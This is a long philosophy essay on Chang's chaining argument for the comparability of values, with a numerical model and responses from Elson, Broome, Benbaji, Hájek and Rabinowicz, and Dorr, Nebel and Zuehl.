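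A vague edge would also explain why the small-step principle seems so plausible. Crispin Wright used "tolerance" for the fact that some changes seem too small to affect whether a vague word applies. Growing one millimetre, for example, does not seem enough to make a short man stop being short. Chang defends her principle similarly, saying that a small change in one respect does not seem powerful enough to end comparability. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, we should expect people to find the principle compelling even if it is false, so its appeal is not evidence against a vague edge.

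Now suppose the edge is sharp, so that some sculptor is comparable with Mozart and the next, with a slightly steadier hand, is not. "Comparable" is then precise, and the chaining argument is not a sorites. But the small-step principle is just the claim that there is no sharp edge, so anyone who believes in one will reject the principle. Elson concludes that the chain adds nothing to the case against a sharp edge, which rests entirely on the defence of the principle.

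The sharp edge is the weaker half of the dilemma on its own, since few people would believe in one. But someone who rejects a sharp edge can still believe in a vague one, and so can explain the principle's appeal without assuming that the principle is true.

Elson claims only that the chaining argument gives incomparabilists no new reason to change their minds, not that parity is false or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. We know that something is wrong with the argument about money because a millionaire is obviously rich. To prove the same about the chain, Elson would have to say that Mozart and Michelangelo are obviously incomparable, which is the point in dispute.

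Chang's own view also gives a reason to distrust intuitions about small steps, because she has to reject the parallel principle about "less creative than Mozart", which is tempting for the same reason. To keep her own principle while rejecting this one, she needs her further claim that losing comparability is a more drastic change than moving to parity.

### Chang's replies to Elson and Andersson

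Chang answered Elson in a note to her 2022 essay. She says his argument depends entirely on the idea that "comparable" can be vague when "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all precise. She admits this is logically possible but finds it implausible. Things are comparable because some particular relation holds between them, so any vagueness in "comparable" should come from vagueness in one of those relations.

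Elson can agree with this. On the view he describes, sculptors near the edge are borderline cases of "comparable with Mozart" because they are borderline cases of "less creative than Mozart". He assumes only that Michelangelo is not one of them. Chang would find it hard to deny that "less creative than Mozart" has borderline cases, because on her view some sculptors must lie between being less creative than Mozart and being on a par with him. She also says in 2002 that her arguments leave room for vagueness in evaluative comparisons. Elson and Chang can therefore both accept a vague edge at the same place on the chain, but they disagree about whether parity or incomparability lies beyond it.

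In *Parity and Comparability*, Andersson charges that the small-step principle begs the question. The charge rests on the idea that small steps can bridge any difference, not on vagueness. Chang replies that incomparable things differ too, and that their differences presumably also break down into small ones, so the existence of small steps does not presuppose comparability. She repeats that her principle covers only some cases, and asks readers to consider examples such as Mozart and Michelangelo for themselves.

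This reply fits awkwardly with Chang's 2002 claim that there is no evaluative difference between incomparable things. She may mean that their merits differ although there is no overall difference between them. But Andersson objects to assuming that each step preserves comparability, not to the idea that small steps can lead from one incomparable thing to another. For that assumption, Chang still relies on the intuition that Elson explains as tolerance.

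### Broome's view that hard comparisons are vague

Broome argued in 1997 that a zone of incomparability cannot have a vague edge, so the idea of such an edge is less secure than Elson's argument may suggest. Broome's argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Applied to creativity, the principle is that if it is false that B is more creative than A, and not false that A is more creative than B, then A is more creative than B. The rationale is that A already has a clear advantage.

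For any sculptor on the supposed vague edge, it is false that he was more creative than Mozart. Because he is a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative than he was. But the collapsing principle then implies that Mozart was more creative, so the sculptor is not a borderline case.

Broome concludes that a zone in which neither artist is more creative would need sharp edges, which he finds implausible for most comparisons. He thinks the comparison is hard because it is usually neither true nor false that one of the two artists was more creative. If he is right, neither incomparabilists nor Chang can claim that such a zone has vague edges.

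Chang acknowledges that Broome's arguments, if correct, would refute her account. She replies that they assume a spectrum of cases. For example, all the banking careers would have to lie on a spectrum, with each one closer than the last to being definitely better than a career in interior design. Small changes can bring in a new value, or make the whole worse, so such a spectrum may not exist. She says that her own argument needs only one spectrum, whereas Broome's conclusion concerns all hard cases. But if the chain she relies on, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, exists and has a borderline sculptor on it, the collapsing principle applies to him.

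The collapsing principle is itself open to doubt. Elson rejects it, although he also favours the view that hard comparisons are vague. Suppose one man "outranks" another if he is bald and the other is not. Herbert is borderline bald, and a second man has a full head of hair. It is false that the second man outranks Herbert, but not false that Herbert outranks him. If the collapsing principle held for "outranks", Herbert would outrank the second man and would therefore be bald, which contradicts his being a borderline case. Broome could say that "outranks" is not a genuine comparative like "balder than". But the example shows that a claim can fail to be true even when it is not false and its converse is false.

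### Crude scales

*Parity, Intransitivity, And A Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradablity* (Benbaji 2008) offers a way to keep Mozart and Michelangelo comparable without treating the case as vague. Linguists often explain "A is heavier than B" as meaning that A's weight is higher than B's on a scale. The places on a scale are completely ordered. So if one box is heavier than a second, and a third is not heavier than the second, then the first is heavier than the third.

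The small-improvement argument suggests that creativity breaks this pattern. Mozart+, who wrote one more piece than Mozart and was otherwise just like him, seems more creative than Mozart but not more creative than Michelangelo.

Benbaji explains the pattern by using more than one scale. Larry has 180 hairs and Barry has 200, but Barry has larger bare patches. If Larry loses a hair, he becomes balder as measured by the number of hairs. We can't measure the difference between Larry and Barry in hairs alone, because their hair is also distributed differently. To compare them, we need a comprehensive scale that includes both features, and this scale may be crude, with a few levels such as "very bald" and "very, very bald". Larry and Barry can both be very, very bald before and after Larry loses the hair. Benbaji calls this relation "crude equality". Mozart, Mozart+ and Michelangelo all stood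 at the very top of their fields, so they were crudely equal in creativity.

If creativity works like this, every sculptor on the chain has a place on the crude scale and so is comparable with Mozart. The small-step principle is then true of the chain. The only vagueness is at the thresholds between levels, where it may be unclear whether a sculptor is crudely equal to Mozart or less creative. The chain is no longer needed to prove comparability, because the shared scale already guarantees it.

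Crude equality is transitive, unlike parity as Chang understands it. Mozart and Mozart+ are therefore crudely equal, although Mozart+ is more creative. Benbaji says there is no contradiction, because people normally use the finer scale of productivity when they compare two artists who are otherwise identical.

The harder question is why a composer and a sculptor should share a scale. Benbaji says we must already have judged that classical music and the visual arts demand the same creativity from people at the very top. A top checkers player, by contrast, is not as creative as Michelangelo. An incomparabilist would deny that we can make this judgement about music and sculpture.

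### Other arguments that proceed by small steps

Philosophers have made similar charges against other small-step arguments in ethics. Warren Quinn imagined a person wearing a device that delivers electric shocks at settings from 0 to 1,000. Adjacent settings feel the same, and the wearer receives $10,000 for each increase. Each increase seems worth accepting, but at 1,000 the wearer would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn concluded that it can be rational to choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it.

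Larry Temkin proposed a series of painful experiences, each slightly less intense than the last but twice as long. Each seems worse than the one before. But a lifetime of mild discomfort, however long, seems better than two years of excruciating torture. Temkin used the example to argue that "better than" may not be transitive.

Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, finds an important difference between these arguments and Chang's. With the shocks and the painful experiences, we can judge each step by itself. At setting 600, for example, the wearer can ask whether an imperceptible increase is worth $10,000 without considering what they decided at setting 599. In Chang's chain, only the early comparisons are easy to judge this way. When we reach sculptors nearly as accomplished as Michelangelo, the main reason to believe they are comparable with Mozart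 is the small-step principle itself.

Elson disagrees about the shocks. He thinks the later increases are not worth accepting for $10,000, and that it is vague where the wearer should stop. But even if he is right, Asgeirsson's point about Chang still holds.

Asgeirsson also tests the arguments using a logic developed by Elia Zardini, in which a series of valid steps may not add up to a valid argument. A claim can support the next one only if we have some reason to accept it other than that it follows from the claim before. A sorites fails because these independent reasons run out. Quinn's and Temkin's arguments pass, since there are new reasons at every step, but Chang's does not. Asgeirsson does not conclude that Chang's argument must be a sorites, because it is unclear whether the independent reasons disappear completely as the chain approaches Michelangelo. Zardini's logic is one of the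 most radical responses to the sorites, and many readers will prefer to keep ordinary logic. They can still accept that the evidence for comparability weakens along the chain.

Parfit used a different test to defend his small-step argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. He said that a sorites relies on steps that are each supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in his argument makes things better. The chaining argument looks like a sorites by this test, because each of its steps is supposed to make no difference to whether the sculptor is comparable with Mozart.

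Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, thinks Parfit's test is not enough, because one can restate his argument with a premise like the one about an extra pound. Pummer looks instead at what the arguments are about. As someone removes grains from a heap of sand, "heap" and "not a heap" eventually become two ways of describing the same collection, so it isn't very puzzling if there is no definite answer about which it is, or if we draw an arbitrary line. But if a doctor gradually anaesthetises a patient, it seems that at each moment the patient either is conscious or is not. These are different possibilities, even if nobody can tell which is the case. Pummer argues that "better" and "not better" are also different possibilities, so an argument about value may remain puzzling even if it has the same form as one about sand.

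If comparability is like this, incomparabilists cannot treat the boundary of incomparability as casually as the boundary of "rich". They would have to explain how a real relation between Mozart and the sculptors stops holding partway along the chain. Chang would face a similar problem, since being less creative than Mozart is also a real relation, and on her view it stops holding on the same chain.

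Pummer adds that some cutoffs are especially hard to believe because a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another kind, as if one more mild obscenity made someone deserve hell instead of heaven. He calls this "hypersensitivity". A small step that ended comparability would look hypersensitive if, as Chang believes, people can't justifiably choose between incomparable options. If they can, the step would change much less.

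## A numerical model of the chain

People find it easy to rank Mozart above Talentlessi and hard to rank him against Michelangelo. A simple numerical model can show where on the chain the easy verdict ends. Suppose that creativity has just two parts, music and sculpture, and that each artist has a score for each. Mozart scores (10, 0), with ten for music and zero for sculpture. Sculptor k scores (0, k), so the chain runs from Talentlessi at k = 1 to Michelangelo at k = 10, and each sculptor differs from the next by one point in sculpture.

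Comparing a composer with a sculptor requires deciding how much music and sculpture each count toward creativity. Let w be the weight on music and 1 − w the weight on sculpture. Mozart's total is then 10w, and sculptor k's total is k(1 − w). Suppose that reasonable people disagree about w, and that any value from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. This model greatly simplifies creativity. Chang calls "weighting" a loose metaphor and doesn't assume that a linear formula connects the parts to the whole.

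### Where the weightings stop agreeing

Mozart scores higher when 10w > k(1 − w), or equivalently when w > k/(10 + k). This threshold is 1/11 (about 0.09) against Talentlessi and 0.375 against sculptor 6, so every acceptable weighting puts Mozart ahead of both. Against sculptor 7 the threshold is about 0.412, so a weight of 0.4 on music puts the sculptor ahead by 4.2 to 4, while a weight of 0.6 puts Mozart ahead by 6 to 2.8.

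| Sculptor | Mozart is ahead if w exceeds | Share of weightings that favour Mozart |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (Talentlessi) | 0.091 | 100% |
| k = 6 | 0.375 | 100% |
| k = 7 | 0.412 | 94% |
| k = 8 | 0.444 | 78% |
| k = 9 | 0.474 | 63% |
| k = 10 (Michelangelo) | 0.500 | 50% |

The last column gives the fraction of the range from 0.4 to 0.6 on which Mozart is ahead. For sculptor 7, Mozart is ahead from 0.412 to 0.6, a length of 0.188 out of 0.2.

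The model also reproduces the small-improvement argument. Let Mozart+ score (10.5, 0). He ranks above Mozart on every weighting, but he ranks above Michelangelo only if w exceeds 10/20.5, or about 0.488, which is true of about 56% of the weightings. He would need a musical score above 15 to rank above Michelangelo on every weighting, and a sculptor would likewise need to score above 15 to rank above Mozart on every weighting. A sculptor who scores between 6⅔ and 15 therefore ranks above Mozart on some weightings and below him on others. No such sculptor ties with Mozart on every weighting, because a tie at one value of w disappears at any other.

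These results depend on the limits on w. If any weight between 0 and 1 were acceptable, someone could give music a weight of 0.05, and Talentlessi would beat Mozart by 0.95 to 0.5. The model would then work like the Pareto rule, and Mozart would not rank above anybody with the slightest ability to carve. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 makes a point of sculpture worth between two-thirds of a point and one and a half points of music. This reflects Chang's assumption that people can balance one merit against another, but only roughly.

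### What the numbers leave open

Agreement ends between sculptor 6 and sculptor 7. The arithmetic doesn't say what relation holds between Mozart and sculptor 7.

*Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, uses a similar model to answer the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, who doubted that Chang's premises could all be true together. Mozart has 100 points for music, Mozart+ has 101 and Michelangelo has 100 for art, and the relative weights of music and art are vague. Liao objected that if it is vague whether Mozart is ahead, then it isn't true that he is neither ahead nor behind. The post therefore adds a rule that one artist counts as more creative only if he is *determinately* ahead, so an artist who is only vaguely ahead does not count as more creative. The post presents this rule as a technical fix that proves the premises consistent, and doesn't claim that value really works this way. The post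 also leaves out the small-step principle.

Chang's own model treats such cases as parity. As Rabinowicz (2008) describes it in *Value Relations*, each legitimate way of understanding the value in question assigns a number to every item, and the model compares two items by the lowest and highest differences between their numbers. Mozart's lead over sculptor 6 is always positive, ranging from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so he was more creative. His lead over sculptor 7 ranges from −0.2 to 3.2, and his lead over Michelangelo from −2 to 2. Both ranges include zero without being zero throughout, so Mozart is on a par with each of these sculptors. An AI system could likewise represent parity with several functions.

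But Rabinowicz points out that this model cannot represent incomparability, because each function gives a number to everything. Anyone who uses it to represent Mozart and Michelangelo has already assumed they are comparable. He also asks how it can be legitimate to evaluate Mozart as more creative if, as parity implies, Mozart was not. He proposes treating the different orderings as permissible *preferences*. Two items are on a par if a person may reasonably prefer either one, and they are incomparable if nobody may reasonably prefer one or be indifferent between them.

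An incomparabilist can keep the same table and interpret it differently. Suppose one artist was more creative than another only if every acceptable weighting puts him ahead, and suppose the Trichotomy Thesis is true. Then none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and sculptor 7, so they are incomparable. Each weighting ranks the two, but the weightings disagree, so the ranking they share leaves this pair out.

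Those who appeal to vagueness treat each weighting as one acceptable way of making "more creative" precise. Elson describes a view of this kind, on which it may be indeterminate who was more creative because it is indeterminate how to weigh the relevant features. Each weighting puts Mozart ahead, puts sculptor 7 ahead or makes them level. So it is true that one of these relations holds, even though it is indeterminate which. Those who appeal to ignorance can also use the table if they suppose that one weight is correct but nobody knows which.

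Whether the small-step principle is true depends on what disagreement among the weightings means. If it means parity, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor and the principle holds along the whole chain. If it means vagueness or ignorance, the principle also holds, but there is no fourth relation. If it means incomparability, the principle fails between sculptor 6 and sculptor 7. The principle therefore needs its own defence.

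The incomparabilist interpretation also raises a difficulty for Chang's restriction of the principle to cases where people can balance the merits. Each weighting in the model balances music against sculpture, but on this interpretation a small step still ends comparability. Chang could reply that the break comes from the rule that every weighting must agree, and that she has already set aside comparisons made by a rule. An incomparabilist could answer that the rule simply describes what happens when balancing is rough. The model can't settle this, because it doesn't explain why the weightings differ.

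### Does comparability come in degrees?

Chang suggested that "comparable" is unlike "bald" because two things either are comparable or are not. The falling percentages count against this. Neither sculptor 7 nor Michelangelo ranks the same way under every weighting, but sculptor 7 ranks the same way under 94% of them, while the weightings split evenly on Michelangelo.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, build a theory on differences like this one. They think neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. Chopin had a narrower range than Bach, so it is a little easier to favour Einstein over him, and easier still over Schumann. Einstein was simply a greater genius than Salieri. In reverse order, the series resembles the chain from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.

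Their theory starts from the class of all permissible preference orderings, many of which come from different weightings of the relevant criteria. One item is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering, and the two are "incommensurable" if the orderings disagree. Two items are more commensurable the closer the orderings are to agreeing about them. If nearly all the orderings rank A above B, A is *almost better* than B. On this account, Mozart was almost more creative than sculptor 7, and Mozart and Michelangelo are as far from commensurable as any pair on the chain.

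Hájek and Rabinowicz call two items "incommensurable" when none of the three standard relations holds between them. Chang uses the word differently, so she could reply that the percentages measure how close Mozart comes to being more creative than a sculptor, and that he is fully comparable with every sculptor.

That reply assumes that sculptor 7 is on a par with Mozart. For an incomparabilist, the same percentages measure how close a pair comes to being comparable, so Chang can't use the claim that comparability has no degrees as neutral evidence that "comparable" isn't vague. The 94% is also awkward for her account of parity, on which the difference between two items favours neither, because nearly every acceptable weighting favours Mozart over sculptor 7. She could answer that how many weightings favour Mozart is a different matter from the direction of the overall difference, but she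 would then have to say what determines that direction.

A property can come in degrees without being vague, however. In the model, the share of weightings that favour Mozart falls smoothly, but it first drops below 100% at exactly k = 6⅔. A vague boundary requires the range of acceptable weights to be vague too, which Hájek and Rabinowicz allow. Suppose it is unclear where between 0.38 and 0.42 the lowest acceptable weight on music lies. The share could then first drop below 100% anywhere between about k = 6.1 and k = 7.2, and sculptor 7 would be a borderline case of someone less creative than Mozart. Incomparabilists who accept this have the vague boundary that Elson's dilemma describes.

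The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. The table spreads the weightings evenly over w. One could instead spread them evenly over the value of a point of sculpture in points of music, which runs from two-thirds to one and a half. Mozart would then be ahead of Michelangelo on 40% of the weightings. Spreading them evenly over the value of a point of music in points of sculpture gives 60%. Hájek and Rabinowicz anticipate this problem. They allow some orderings to count for more than others, and say that the exact numbers matter less than the structure that different ways of counting share. Under all three ways of counting here, Mozart's advantage is complete up to 6⅔, shrinks steadily after that and disappears by 15.

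### Small losses that add up

Degrees can also explain why the small-step principle seems so plausible even if it is false. If each step is a tenth of a point instead of a whole point, every weighting favours Mozart over the sculptor at 6.6, and 99.4% favour him over the sculptor at 6.7, a difference that would be easy to miss. Each later step lowers the share by less than two percentage points, but it has fallen to 50% by the time the chain reaches Michelangelo, 34 steps after 6.6.

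So a weaker principle is true throughout the model, namely that a small step makes only a small difference to how far the weightings agree. Someone could easily rely on this principle while believing it to be Chang's. At any one step, the verdict stays the same under almost every weighting, but under each weighting it changes somewhere along the chain. The sculptor overtakes Mozart at 6⅔ when w = 0.4, at about 8.2 when w = 0.45, and at 10 when w = 0.5.

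Hájek and Rabinowicz use the same kind of explanation for the Repugnant Conclusion. They think that people mistake "almost better" for "better" at some of the steps from one population to the next. "Better" is transitive, but "almost better" is not. Suppose there are four populations and three permissible rankings, each listed from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three rankings put population 2 above population 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3, yet all three put 1 above 4. The pattern holds for longer series, with larger majorities. With 101 populations and 100 rankings, each population after the first ranks above its predecessor in 99 of the rankings, and the first ranks above the last in all 100.

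Rankings could take this form if each contained a threshold of quality below which no increase in numbers makes up for the loss. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine populations who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G or the local army band. Everyone agrees that music turns into muzak at some point in the series, but not on where. The solution is limited because "almost better" becomes transitive again if it requires one item to rank above another in all but a negligible share of an infinite set of rankings. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call degrees of incommensurability a step forward but argue that this approach avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks.

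This drawback matters less for the chain of sculptors, because explaining the appeal of the small-step principle doesn't require any particular view about populations. But the explanation undermines only the argument, and Chang's conclusion could still be true. Hájek and Rabinowicz call two things incomparable only if no permissible ordering ranks them, and they doubt that two things of the same general category can be incomparable in this sense. If people may reasonably prefer either Mozart's creativity or Michelangelo's, the two artists are comparable by this standard, and the chain isn't needed to show this.

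Chang probably wouldn't welcome this support because, as Rabinowicz notes, she doesn't accept that claims about value are claims about which preferences are permissible. Rabinowicz doesn't defend the chaining argument, which he thinks one could dismiss as a sorites. He argues only that parity is conceptually possible.

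## From comparability to a complete ranking

Suppose that the chaining argument is sound and that small steps link every hard pair of goods to an easy one. Any two goods that fall under the same covering consideration are then comparable, as Chang maintains in her Oxford thesis. But a ranking of those goods may still be incomplete. If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, neither was at least as creative as the other, so a ranking by creativity neither places one above the other nor ranks them as equals.

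### What parity does to a ranking

Equally good items fall into tiers. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C, so every item belongs to one tier and the tiers form a line from worst to best. Parity doesn't sort items like this because it is not transitive. On Chang's view, Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart and also with Mozart+, a hypothetical Mozart who wrote one more piece. If parity were transitive, Mozart and Mozart+ would be on a par, but Mozart+ was more creative.

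For the same reason, assigning each artist a single number cannot represent parity. Suppose higher numbers mean greater creativity, and Mozart scores 100 and Mozart+ scores 101. If Michelangelo scores above 100, he counts as more creative than Mozart. If he scores below 101, he counts as less creative than Mozart+. Every number is above 100 or below 101, so any score for Michelangelo ranks him wrongly against at least one of them.

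Someone might try to fix this with a margin, so that an artist counts as more creative only if he leads by more than, say, 0.9 points, and smaller leads count as parity. Michelangelo could then score 100.5 and be on a par with both Mozart and Mozart+. But suppose Michelangelo+ carved one more statue than Michelangelo. To count as more creative than Michelangelo, he must score above 101.4. He then also counts as more creative than Mozart, with whom he should be on a par.

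Changing the margin doesn't help. Mozart+ outscores Michelangelo by at most the margin, and Michelangelo+ outscores Michelangelo by more than the margin, so Michelangelo+ scores higher than Mozart+. Exchanging the two artists gives the opposite result, which is a contradiction. Parity needs several numbers for each item, such as one for each acceptable way of weighing music against sculpture, so a scalar objective cannot express it.

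Chang therefore has to deny the principle that anyone more creative than Mozart is also more creative than every artist who isn't more creative than Mozart. Benbaji uses crude scales to defend this principle.

### Adding the Trichotomy Thesis

The Trichotomy Thesis implies that if Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, one of them was at least as creative as the other. It also implies that the whole ranking is complete if every pair is comparable, but showing that every pair is comparable requires a chain for each hard pair, not just the one that Chang needs.

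Someone who accepts both the chaining argument and the Trichotomy Thesis must reject a premise of the small-improvement argument, because the three claims in Chang's triad can't all be true. It is hard to deny that Mozart+ was more creative than Mozart. So they must say either that one of Mozart and Michelangelo was more creative than the other, or that the two were exactly equal and one extra piece made Mozart+ more creative than Michelangelo.

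Justin Klocksiem finds the Trichotomy Thesis intuitive and plausible, and defends it by arguing that a version of the main argument against it is unsound. He states the thesis as a claim about comparable things, so his defence allows for incomparable pairs. It would yield a complete ranking only if combined with something like the chaining argument.

### An argument from comparative words

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue for completeness without using a chain. Their evidence is how people reason with words such as "better", "healthier" and "more creative". They defend the principle that, for every adjective F with a comparative form, if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other.

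Dorr and colleagues call this principle Comparability, but it is much stronger than comparability in Chang's sense. Chang considers two goods on a par comparable, but such a pair violates the principle, so Dorr and colleagues count her as a believer in incomparability.

The condition that each thing be at least as F as itself excludes cases that Chang calls noncomparable. The number five has no colour, so it is doubtful that it is at least as blue as itself, and the principle does not imply that it is more or less blue than the sky, or equally blue. The adjective must also keep the same meaning throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but the seminar is long in time and the avenue in space.

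Dorr and colleagues also set aside phrases that only look like comparatives. Logicians call one claim "stronger" than another when it entails the other and not vice versa, which leaves many pairs of claims unranked. *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither is at least as edifying *and* entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues think that "and" here joins two separate comparisons. The Pareto rule for social outcomes also joins separate comparisons, which would explain why it can leave pairs of outcomes unranked when "better" cannot.

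Their main evidence is that certain inferences seem valid. Someone who learns that Anna's essay isn't as good as Ben's will conclude that Ben's is better. If the essays could be on a par, this inference would be invalid, because Anna's could fail to be as good as Ben's without Ben's being better. People also infer from "Anna's essay is no better than Ben's" that Ben's is at least as good, and from "Anna's essay is no less interesting than Ben's" that Anna's is at least as interesting. These inferences seem just as good with an invented adjective, so their appeal doesn't depend on any view about essays.

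A believer in parity could try to explain the inferences in other ways, for example by treating "not as good as" as an idiom for "worse than". But if none of Anna's essays was as good as Ben's, it still seems to follow that Ben's was better than any of hers, even though the negation is in "none" and the phrase "not as good as" doesn't appear. Nor do people generally reason like this about relations. Nobody infers that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

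Or perhaps comparative sentences take for granted that the two things can be ranked, as "Ryan's Ferrari is in the garage" takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences such as "Even if Anna's essay is better than Ben's, she will only get an A minus", which sounds fine even to someone who thinks the essays might be impossible to rank. The explanation would also be awkward for Chang, because her claim that neither artist was more creative would take for granted that one was more creative or that they were equally creative, which she denies.

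Finally, people might treat the inferences as valid because they work in most cases. Dorr and colleagues answer that most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food" entails "this is not pecan pie". They concede that the inference is less compelling when worded as "It is not the case that Anna's essay is as good as Ben's, so Ben's is better". They suggest that the longer negation sounds like a refusal to make the comparison. A believer in parity could say that the longer wording makes the negation explicit, and that people then notice the possibility of parity, which they had overlooked.

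### A chain against parity

Dorr and colleagues also use a chain argument, but against parity. Their example compares a career as a clarinettist, the same career with $10 more in salary, and a legal career that is supposedly on a par with both. If there is such a legal career for one clarinettist's salary, there should be one for every clarinettist's salary, because the trade-offs are just as hard. So a chain that alternates between clarinet and law can lead from the worst-paid clarinettist to the best-paid, with each career on a par with the next.

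People also infer from "Kara is healthy and Sam is not" that Kara is healthier than Sam. Dorr and colleagues call this pattern Strong Monotonicity. Applied to careers, it implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good, so the two can't be on a par. But then no good career on the chain can be next to one that isn't good, so either all of these careers are good or none of them is, which is absurd.

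Suppose, for example, that a clarinettist's career is good at $40,010 and not good at $40,000, and that a legal career is on a par with both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinettist's career at $40,000. If it isn't good, it is worse than the one at $40,010. Either way, it isn't on a par with both, which contradicts the supposition.

Someone who believes in parity could say that no legal career is on a par with both of the clarinet careers at this boundary. But the trade-offs between law and music don't change at $40,000. The same problem arises at other salaries for "very good" and "extremely good", so this reply would need many such exceptions.

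The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Dorr and colleagues report that Johan Gustafsson did so in 2020 for the word "good", because the principle conflicts with incomparability given some further assumptions about value. A believer in parity can explain how the principle might fail. Suppose a career is good if and only if it is better than a certain standard career. A clarinettist's career could be slightly better than the standard, while a legal career is on a par with the standard and therefore not good. It doesn't follow that the clarinettist's career is better than the legal one. Dorr and colleagues would say that this gives up something obvious, and it is strange to call one career good and another not good but deny that the good one is better.

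Because "good" is vague, their argument can be accused of being a sorites, but Chang's chain is more open to that charge. The evidence for comparability in Chang's chain weakens as the sculptors get closer to Michelangelo. In their argument, we can ask whether some legal career is equally hard to compare with both clarinet careers in each neighbouring pair, and the answer does not depend on earlier pairs.

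### Their answer to small improvements

Dorr and colleagues still have to explain why the small-improvement argument is so persuasive. Like Broome, they appeal to vagueness. People say of Herbert, the borderline case of baldness, that he is not bald but is not *not* bald either. This is literally a contradiction, but they mean that Herbert is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, someone who says that neither of two comedians was funnier, and that they weren't equally funny, may mean only that none of these three relations definitely holds, in which case one of them may still hold.

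The premises that neither career is better, and that a ten-dollar raise doesn't make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's, may rest on the same hasty step from "not definitely better" to "not better". Dorr and colleagues point out that philosophers usually hedge these premises. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about some comparisons, and Chang's career example begins with a supposition about what people "rationally judge". This evidence is suggestive at best, because Chang elsewhere writes without hedging that neither Eunice nor Eunice* is the better philosopher.

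Dorr and colleagues also answer Chang's claim that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases. They describe a series of careers that alternates between two fields and gradually improves, so that a believer in parity judges each career to be on a par with the next. That person will also tend to deny, for each neighbouring pair, that one career is good and the other isn't. But together these denials imply that if the last career is good, so is the first. The judgements about "good" must therefore be a product of vagueness, and Dorr and colleagues think they feel no different from the judgements about "better".

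They suggest another explanation, which resembles Benbaji's crude scales. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would have given one of them the better CV. The chair's standard for "equally good" allows small differences. The standard becomes much stricter when someone compares a clarinettist's career with the same career plus ten dollars. So "neither career is better" may be true by the loose standard and "the raise makes the clarinettist's career better" by the strict one, but no single standard makes all the premises true.

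They agree with Broome that vagueness explains hard comparisons, but they reject his collapsing principle. Suppose that a sculptor is soldering a crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue is heavier. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Then only some of the crown would be part of the statue, which is clearly wrong.

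If Dorr and colleagues are right that one of the standard relations always holds, Mozart was comparable with every sculptor on the chain. The small-step principle is then true, but nobody needs the chain to prove comparability.

Some theories of value conflict with the view of Dorr and colleagues. According to Rabinowicz, one thing is better than another if people are required to prefer it, so when people may prefer either of two things, neither is better and they are not equally good. Dorr and colleagues reject this analysis partly because of a case where the only permissible attitudes are preferring A to B and being indifferent between them. On Rabinowicz's account, A is then at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, yet A is not better than B. Dorr and colleagues find this unacceptable, while Rabinowicz seems willing to accept it.

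It is also unclear how much English grammar can show about value. Chang could stop using ordinary comparatives and say that some relation people have reason to care about leaves some pairs unranked. Dorr and colleagues allow technical terms but warn that people who redefine a familiar word often slip back into its ordinary meaning. The warning is fair, but it does not show that the technical relation is unimportant.

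### Preference, confidence and what one ought to do

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, use the principle to defend three conclusions that most philosophers reject.

Dorr and colleagues argue that everyone has complete preferences, including irrational people. On this view, someone with some preferences about tea and some about coffee must either prefer one to the other or be indifferent. They argue that preferring tea to coffee is the same as liking tea more, and being indifferent is the same as liking the two equally. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes hang gliding more than scuba diving but prefers scuba diving. In Irish and Finnish, people usually express preferences with a comparative, such as "I like tea more than coffee". Since "like" has a comparative form, Dorr and colleagues conclude that people must like one drink at least as much as the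 other.

This would rule out the case in de Sousa's original small-improvement argument, in which someone has no preference between two options and is not indifferent either. Dorr and colleagues think that people who seem to be in this situation do have a preference, or are indifferent, but do not know which. For example, a person can look for a preference between two cuisines, fail to find one, and wrongly conclude that they have none.

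John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work helped found modern decision theory, assumed that preferences are complete but thought it "very dubious" whether this assumption is appropriate. Many economists understand a preference as a disposition to choose, and on that view preferences can be incomplete because a person may not reliably choose either option. Dorr and colleagues reply that dispositions come in degrees, so one can ask which option a person is *more* disposed to choose.

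Dorr and colleagues' argument also seems to prove too much. If preferring is liking more, then even irrational people have transitive preferences, because "more" is transitive. Most theorists think experiments have shown otherwise. Dorr and colleagues say that anyone who finds this implication incredible should question the link between preferring and liking, since the transitivity of "more" is much less controversial than their own principle.

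Their second conclusion is that every belief has an exact numerical degree of confidence. Someone who is certain that a ball will be drawn at random from an urn of three red and seven green balls should be 30 per cent confident that it will be red. If a person is always more confident, less confident or equally confident that it will rain as that such a draw will be red, then comparing rain with enough different urns leaves only one number for their confidence in rain. It may still be vague which number that is, just as it is vague exactly how many hairs a person needs in order not to be bald.

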